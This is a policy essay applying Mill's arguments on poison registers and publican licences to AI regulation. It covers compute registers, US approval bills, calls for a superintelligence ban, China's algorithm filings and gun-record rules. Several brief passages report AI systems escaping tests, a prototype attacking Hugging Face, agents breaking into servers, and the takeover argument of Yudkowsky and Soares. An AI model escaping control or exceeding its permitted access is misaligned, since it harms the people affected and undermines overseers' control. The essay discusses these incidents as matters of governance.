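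### Publicans and violent drunkards

Mill supports stricter controls than a register for public houses, where he thinks offences are especially likely to start. He would license only keepers of good reputation and let the law set opening hours that make the houses easier to watch. A keeper could lose his licence over repeated fights, even if he was simply unable to prevent them, or if criminals met there to plan offences.

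An AI company that runs a model on its own machines is a little like a publican, since customers use the model there and the company can watch them and bar them. On this analogy, the state could require the company to show that it can prevent serious misuse and to let inspectors see its work. The state could also withdraw the company's permission to operate after repeated accidents, even if the company meant no harm, just as a publican could lose his licence over repeated fights he did not want. But Mill's objection to limiting the number of public houses would also rule out a cap on AI companies meant merely to make AI scarcer.

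Published model weights are more like a bottle that the customer takes home. Mill applies his rule "at least" to drink consumed on the spot, and leaves it unclear whether he would restrict other sellers in the same way. Licensing publicans makes sense largely because they can see what their customers are doing, but someone who has published a model mostly can't see how it is used. A state that wanted to control published weights would therefore need a different argument.

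If a man convicted of drunken violence got drunk again, Mill would penalise him under a restriction "personal to himself", and would punish any further drunken offence more severely. A court could similarly bar a convicted hacker from AI models that are good at breaking into computers. A company whose agents had broken into other people's servers could face closer inspection, and a larger fine if it happened again.

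These restrictions are fairer than a high-risk profile because they depend on what someone has already done. That also means they can't prevent a first offence, which might itself be catastrophic.

### Approval before release

In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three substantial proposals that existed by early December, none of which is law yet. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

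Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licence in Friedman's sense, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would leave the testing to independent organisations.

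The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its three sponsors, one of them a Republican, announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) and have since released a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The tests would therefore cover a system that a company never meant to release, like the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a project almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

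Supporters of such rules argue mainly that companies can't be trusted to supervise themselves. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, says Congress made that mistake with social media, and he wants independent monitors inside AI companies. A letter to the Senate's leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) and signed by Consumer Reports and others, argues that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. It asks for compulsory, independent audits and binding standards set by the government, and says openness without such standards will keep falling short.

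On this view, safeguards for AI models can't depend on finding the culprit afterwards, as Mill's did. They also can't assume that the person who writes the entry has little reason to leave things out, which Mill could take for granted about druggists. The view is compatible with AI models having honest uses, and with blocking a model being a burden on honest users.

Mill's objection to the medical certificate applies only partly to requiring approval for an AI model. A developer would seek approval once, and then a million customers could use the model without asking anybody, so the burden on each would be tiny. But if officials refused, all million would go without it, whereas a doctor who refused a certificate would stop only one buyer.

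The case for approval is therefore strongest when tests can reveal a risk of harm that nobody could repair later. It is much weaker for a model that might, say, give bad tax advice, since customers can sue over that.

### The case for a ban

Some people think that no test would be good enough for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, though senators did not expect any of the AI bills then under discussion to advance.

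The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably. The statement also says that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, so its signatories are not asking for a ban on all AI. In Mill's terms, they deny that superintelligence has a legitimate use yet, because nobody knows how to use it safely.

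The demand for public support is less in keeping with Mill's views, because he distrusted majorities that wanted to control other people's conduct. But the conduct he was defending mainly concerned the person himself. If a company is going to risk everyone's lives, it is reasonable for everyone to have a say.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train AI systems rather than design them, and so cannot choose what a system will end up wanting. A superintelligence would probably want something incompatible with human survival, and would be able to get it. Developers could not learn from the failure, because nobody would survive to try again. On this view, the outcome is the same whoever builds the system and whatever they intend, so a register that separates honest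 buyers from murderers is pointless.

If they are right, Mill's argument supports a ban on superintelligence, since he would prohibit a poison that had no use except murder. But to enforce the ban, they would also restrict things that have other uses. They suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That limit is about a hundredth of the threshold in the November chip rule. They would also outlaw publishing research into more powerful AI techniques. A university laboratory that studies proteins could easily own nine such chips. Monitoring the laboratory might involve little more than a register, but the limits on research would stop some honest work altogether.

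The larger the possible disaster, the more honest work is worth giving up to make it less likely. Suppose a ban costs a billion users $1,000 each per year, or $1 trillion in total, and we value each life at $10 million. If the disaster would kill a million people, the ban is worth its cost only if it lowers the yearly risk by at least 10 percentage points. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, lowering it by 1 in 80,000 is enough.

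A classical liberal, who like Mill or Hayek wants firm limits on government power, would probably distrust the second result. Nobody can measure a yearly risk of 1 in 80,000 for something that has never happened. Anyone who can describe how an activity might end the world could use the same calculation to ban it, which is the kind of abuse Mill feared from government's preventive function. They would therefore ask for evidence of a particular danger, and for the least restrictive rule that would address it.

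Mill might also prefer private supervision to a government licence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that accept such supervision from lawsuits over what users do with their models, but not from lawsuits over harm from the developers' own use of them. This could work for ordinary misuse, but it doesn't help much with a catastrophe. The threat of a lawsuit is already weak there, so protection from one gives developers little reason to take part.

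None of this directly answers Yudkowsky and Soares, who think disaster is close to certain and so don't rely on the 1 in 80,000 figure. To answer them, the classical liberal has to show that we would get usable warnings before a disaster. He can point to the incidents of 2026, in which AI systems escaped from tests and did limited damage, and developers found out what had gone wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a safeguard that contains a weaker system may fail the first time it faces one strong enough to defeat us.

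## How preventive powers can be abused, and how a register can be limited

A government that gains powers to prevent a catastrophe can also use them when no catastrophe is likely. We can restate Mill's warning about preventive power as an argument that ends in absurdity:

1. Suppose the state may control anything that makes some crime easier.
2. Nearly every freedom makes some crime easier.
3. The state may therefore control nearly every freedom.

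The second premise is true, but nobody who values liberty can accept the conclusion, so the first premise must be false. The state may still restrict some things that help criminals, but it needs a further reason. For Mill, it is enough that an article has no honest use, that someone is evidently preparing a crime, or that the rule places almost no burden on honest people.

Computers make the second premise even harder to deny. Without arsenic, a farmer had more trouble killing rats but could still write to his newspaper. People use the same computer to write letters, keep accounts, organise protests and commit fraud. An official who disliked any of these activities could truthfully say that computers make some crime easier.

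Rules for very large training runs may come to have this problem too, although they seem to avoid it now because they affect only a few companies. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls as fast as in the earlier example, a government that wants to keep covering that ability has to lower its threshold from 10^25 operations to about 4 × 10^22 within five years. Eight H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could perform that many operations in about five months. The rule would then cover university departments and some hobbyists, even if every official who lowered the threshold had an honest reason.

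A register gives officials less power than a licence does, but governments can still abuse it in at least four ways. They can use the records for other purposes, make registration depend on official approval, treat similar applicants differently, or write rules that protect established firms.

### Gun records that the government kept

Since 1968, American gun dealers have had to record their sales. The police can trace a gun through the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), but since 1979 Congress has forbidden ATF to spend money on combining dealers' records. GAO's *Firearms Data* (2016), an audit of four ATF databases, found that ATF had not always complied with this rule in two of them.

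ATF kept the electronic records of some closed firms on a single server of its own. It also ran a programme from 2007 to 2009 that broke the rule, and did not delete the resulting data until March 2016. A technical fault let its agents see buyers' details that ATF policy barred them from seeing. Another database contained more than 10,000 names that ATF had not consistently deleted after two years, though its policy required it to.

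These breaches concern storage and access and don't show that ATF used the names to harass lawful gun owners. But keeping records makes it possible for officials to misuse them, and ATF kept some of these for years longer than it should have.

### How filing became permission in China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), started with something close to a register. From March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion had to file information about them within ten working days of starting the service. They had to list their data sets and assess their own security. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) concluded that filing did not appear to give the government direct access to the algorithms or their code.

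The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) extended the same filing procedure to chatbots, image generators and similar services if they could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies also had to carry out a security assessment. Officials could inspect a service, and could suspend it if the company refused to correct a violation. As written, the rules apparently still allowed a company to launch a service before filing.

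The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* and found that, in practice, officials had added a second, much harder filing for models offered to the public. A company had to submit a security report, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also had to give officials accounts to test the model before launch. If officials didn't like the answers, the company adjusted the model and tried again. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

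Scholars have disagreed about whether this system is a register or a licensing system. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' view that many companies merely had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan thought the system was more like licensing, because officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. By the definitions used here, Sheehan is right, since a company can supply every document and still not be allowed to launch. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) also describe the system as approval before launch. They say that offering a service without a filing number is illegal, and that some app stores have removed apps that did not comply.

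Refusals under this system are hard to see. Officials don't formally reject a model, according to one of Bit Wise's lawyers, and the government publishes only successful filings. A company that has spent a year revising its model may therefore have no decision to appeal.

The lawyers expected the tests to focus on a model's output. The 2023 measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and they prohibit content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. Someone might support checks before launch because a model could help a terrorist make a virus, but officials can use the same checks to control the model's output about politics.

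The system has grown quickly. Cui (2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counted 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025. The CAC's notice of the latest filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026.

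Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler registration with local officials, open to applications that run on a model already on file. This is much closer to Mill's register, but it is available only after the company behind the model has satisfied the regulator.

Filing an AI model in Beijing now takes two months on average, which GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports as an improvement. A druggist could presumably complete an entry in a poisons register in a few minutes.

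Pi and colleagues also show how easily a government can add to a register. China began with recommendation algorithms, then added AI-generated images, voices and video, then chatbots, and in 2025 introduced a duty to label AI-made content. At the end of that year, it published draft rules for AI systems that imitate human companions, and the CAC's latest batch of filings includes one such service. Some local governments also use the filings to decide who gets a subsidy. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. Pi and colleagues regard this adaptability as useful, but it is also what Friedman warned about when he said that registration tends to grow.

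China controlled speech online long before it registered algorithms, so the register didn't create that power. Pi and colleagues couldn't observe how officials check what companies submit. But officials in any country could delay accepting a filing, unless by law the filing takes effect as soon as the company submits it.

### Unequal treatment and established firms

When officials work from unwritten standards, similar applicants may get different answers. Bit Wise found that what happened to one Chinese company might not happen to another, or to the same company three months later. Sources disagreed about whether provincial officials tested models themselves or just forwarded the documents. This is evidence of inconsistency rather than favouritism, although inconsistency would make favouritism harder to detect. Laws can also explicitly treat people unequally, as the proposed clause against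 women buying arsenic did and the November chip rule does to a Singaporean hospital.

In *On Liberty*, Mill thought that letting governments exclude people from a profession for supposed lack of qualifications would give them "too dangerous a power". He wanted advanced examinations to be voluntary, with a certificate for everyone who passed but no legal advantage for holding one. His respectability test for publicans was looser than an examination, and an official could easily use it to turn away someone he disliked.

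Rules can also favour established firms even when officials apply them fairly. The clearest case in this history is the Pharmacy Act of 1868, which restricted the sale of many poisons to qualified pharmacists after their society had campaigned for it.

China's filings provide some evidence on whether this has happened with AI. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 registered algorithms from 3,787 companies and other bodies by November 2025, and 76% of these bodies had registered only one. The five with the most entries (Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaobing) had 105 in total, or less than 2%. So the system has not kept small companies out altogether. But most of these algorithms probably went through only the easier filing, and the list leaves out companies that gave up, so we can't tell from it how many did.

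### The case against controlling computation

Adam Thierer, who writes on technology policy for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks controls on AI may do more harm than the risks they are meant to prevent. In a 2023 post on the Technology Liberation Front's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics* page, he argues that some policymakers are waging a "war on computation" that replaces a hypothetical risk from powerful AI with "a very real existential risk (authoritarian govt control over computation/science)".

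Thierer mainly opposes licences, new agencies and global regulators. He argues that existing American agencies can deal with many harms after they appear. His examples include a 2023 recall of the self-driving software in more than 300,000 Teslas. Acting after harm appears is closer to Mill's punitory function than to his preventive one. A recall works for a car whose maker can update its software over the air, but not for model weights that strangers have copied.

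Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, says that a model's creator can't ensure that nobody uses it to do harm, just as the developer of "a web browser, calculator, or word processor" can't. The comparison is strongest for models whose weights are published, since a company that runs a model on its own machines keeps some control over its use.

Montana's legislators turned a similar view into law. Their *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers government restrictions on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes. If such a restriction infringes people's rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public, which the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. It defines computational resources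 broadly, including sensors, networks, cryptography and analogue tools.

The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* praises the law for creating "a clear default of freedom", and Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute* calls it "first-rate AI policy". The law's test is a good answer to Mill's warning, because an official who wants to restrict computers has to show that the restriction is necessary and can't just say that computers help criminals.

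The test may be less strict than it sounds. The Act's examples of compelling interests include preventing nuisances from data centres, so limiting noise from a cooling system might qualify. The Act also binds only state and local government, so it does not affect the federal chip rule.

The Act would probably allow a register like Mill's. Requiring a cloud provider to record its customers' names doesn't obviously restrict anyone's use of a computer, though a customer who wanted to stay anonymous might argue that it does. A licence clearly restricts use, so to defend one, Montana would have to show that less restrictive means, most obviously a register, would fail.

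Supporters of registers can reply that the abuses come from how a government designs a register, not from keeping records. Pi and colleagues compare China's system with a British register of the algorithms that public bodies use. The British register became compulsory for central government in February 2024 and had about 80 entries by 2025. Nobody has to approve an entry, and a department that leaves out a tool can still use it. Anyone can search the entries online.

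The British register shows that compulsory registration doesn't have to turn into licensing. But it covers the government's own tools, so officials have less reason to tighten it than they would a register of private companies' tools. Its entries can also go out of date when nobody checks them. In 2022 two police forces registered a tool for predicting domestic abuse and promised to add an assessment of its effects before they used it. By 2025 they had put the project on hold but had not updated the entry, so the public could learn of the pause only from other sources.

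A House of Lords committee recommended regular reviews of the British register and some penalty for missing or incomplete entries. A penalty needn't involve any power to refuse, since a court could fine a company for a false entry, as magistrates could under the Arsenic Act.

### Who should know, and who should decide

Mill ends *On Liberty* by asking how a government can benefit from central knowledge without taking over too much of what people do. He recommends "the greatest dissemination of power consistent with efficiency", with as much information as possible gathered at the centre and shared from there.

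He explains this with local government. Locally elected officers would do most of the work, while a central body would have the right to know everything they did. It would collect experience from every district and from abroad, and tell each district what the others had learned. Only the legislature could make the rules for local officers. If an officer broke one, the central body could enforce it only by going to a court or asking the local voters to dismiss him.

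An AI office built on this plan could pass on reports of accidents and take developers to court for breaking the law. It could not, as Chinese officials did, invent a new requirement and hold up a model until the developer met it.

Mill allows an exception for the Poor Law Board, which supervised local relief for the poor and had some power to make rules and give orders. He thinks these powers were justified because a badly run district sent its paupers into others. Harm from an AI model can spread much further, so someone could use Mill's exception to defend a stronger AI office. But he limits the exception to a "peculiar case" of deep-rooted mismanagement, and if an office treated every model as peculiar, his rule would no longer limit it.

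A more basic problem with applying this passage to a register of buyers is that Mill's central body watches public officers, who spend other people's money and answer to voters. A farmer who buys arsenic or a student who rents a chip doesn't act for the public. Mill's claim that the centre should know "all that is done" therefore supports the British register of government algorithms better than it supports a list of private customers. Large AI companies are somewhere in between, since they are private but their decisions can affect millions of people who have no say in them.

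The information in a register also gives officials power. Suppose a minister can't stop a newspaper from renting compute, but can see from a register how much it rents and from whom. He could hint to the provider that replacing the newspaper with another customer would be better for business. Since he would have given no order, a court would have nothing to overturn. Mill worries that each new function extends the government's influence over people's "hopes and fears". A company hoping for a subsidy from Shenzhen, for example, would have a reason to avoid displeasing the city's government.

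Mill's requirement that only the legislature make rules doesn't fully answer this objection. It prevents an official from giving unauthorised orders, but not from dropping hints. A later legislature could also change the rules quickly, and it would already have the list. The safest protection is to keep officials from ever having a complete list, as Congress tried to do with guns.

### The American ban on a gun registry

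In 1978, ATF proposed that dealers report most of their gun sales every three months. The reports would have left out the names of ordinary buyers, but critics still thought they would lead to a registration system. Congress refused to fund the plan.

In 1986 Congress went further and prohibited any new regulation that would require dealers to transfer their records to a government facility, or that would establish "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions" (US Code 2018). Officials may still ask about a gun during a criminal investigation. NRA-ILA (2021), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, describes the change as protecting gun owners from "the threat of registration".

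The police can still trace a gun they find at a crime scene. ATF uses the gun's markings to identify the manufacturer, asks which wholesaler bought it, and follows the sales to the shop that sold it to a member of the public. ATF traces guns only for genuine criminal investigations, according to its *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025).

Gun tracing often works. ATF (2026) says it handles more than 600,000 trace requests a year and that about 75% produce a useful lead. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in 2022, a trace of the gun he had left behind identified him, and the police arrested him within hours. In 2023, ATF traced a gun from a mass shooting in Los Angeles County after California's own system had found no match. ATF chose these cases to defend its work, so they probably show tracing at its best.

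The extra work of tracing guns without a central registry is clearest when a dealer has closed. A dealer that closes without a successor must send its records to ATF, which had about 297 million images of such records by 2016. Staff can't search the text of these images, so they have to look through them by hand. ATF converts even electronic records into a form that nobody can search. It used this archive in about 36% of the traces it completed in the 2015 fiscal year. Congress accepted a good deal of extra work to keep the government from building a list, though these figures don't measure how many criminals escaped because a search took too long.

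Computers may weaken this protection. Schlangen (2026), in *Congress Banned a Gun Registry; AI Inference May Render the Prohibition Obsolete*, argues that the debate has concentrated on ATF's scanned records and overlooked what AI could infer. For example, an agency that could see who bought ammunition, hunting licences and gun safes might be able to guess who owned guns without checking dealers' records. A ban on central records would not prevent that unless it also limited how officials combined other data.

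### Safeguards for a register of AI inputs

Leaving the records with the seller is easier for compute than for guns, since there are few large cloud providers and they are less likely to close than a small gun shop. But it protects customers less, because an official who wanted a list of gun owners would have to visit thousands of dealers, while five companies could give him the names of most people who rent a lot of compute. Developers that own their chips would have to keep their own records.

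Requiring a court order to see the records would make it harder for officials to search them out of curiosity or spite, though how much harder would depend on judges' willingness to refuse. Gun traces don't require a court order, and dealers must answer within 24 hours. The delay in getting an order could matter if an attack were under way, so the law could let officials look first in an emergency and explain the search to a judge afterwards. A judge is most useful when officials want to search many people's records at once, because most of those people will be innocent.

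Limits on use work best when officials can't easily break them. ATF's online system for searching the records of large gun manufacturers and wholesalers accepts only a serial number, so an agent can use it to learn where a gun he has found went, but not to list every gun owner in Ohio.

This limit would remove most of a compute register's value. A computer attack leaves no serial number, so investigators would have to search by customer or by pattern of use, the kinds of search most open to abuse. The law could at least name the crimes that justify such a search and forbid officials to share the results with bodies such as the tax or immigration authorities.

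The law can keep a register from becoming a licence by making each filing take effect when the company submits it. Officials could still ask questions and take the company to court over a false answer, but the company would not have to wait for them. A dangerous project could therefore start before anyone had read the entry. Where that risk is too great, the government needs a licensing system and should say so, as the sponsors of the approval bills in Congress do. Applicants would then have published requirements to meet and could appeal against a refusal.

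How long to keep an entry depends on how long after the sale someone might misuse the product. A poisoner probably used his arsenic within weeks, but a gun can last for decades. In 2026, ATF proposed letting dealers destroy old records and requiring itself to destroy those it holds. Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, says in its *Comment on Proposed Rule on "Firearm Records Retention Periods"* (2026) that millions of key records could be destroyed.

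For compute, the 2024 Commerce proposal set a minimum retention period of two years but no maximum, and it would make sense to add one. Records of large training runs could be kept longer than those of small customers, because someone may misuse a model years after it is trained and because far fewer people would appear in the training records.

Finally, the government should publish figures on how the register works, including how many searches officials made, for which crimes, how many entries they deleted on time, and how long filings took. Figures on the models that never got through China's system would show much more about it than the list of successes does. Mill thought that officials sink into routine unless equally able people outside the government can criticise them, and those critics need information to do so.

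Statistics might not have revealed that ATF kept some names too long, because ATF itself would have compiled the statistics. The problem became known after members of Congress asked GAO to examine the databases, so a register also needs an outside auditor with access to the records themselves.
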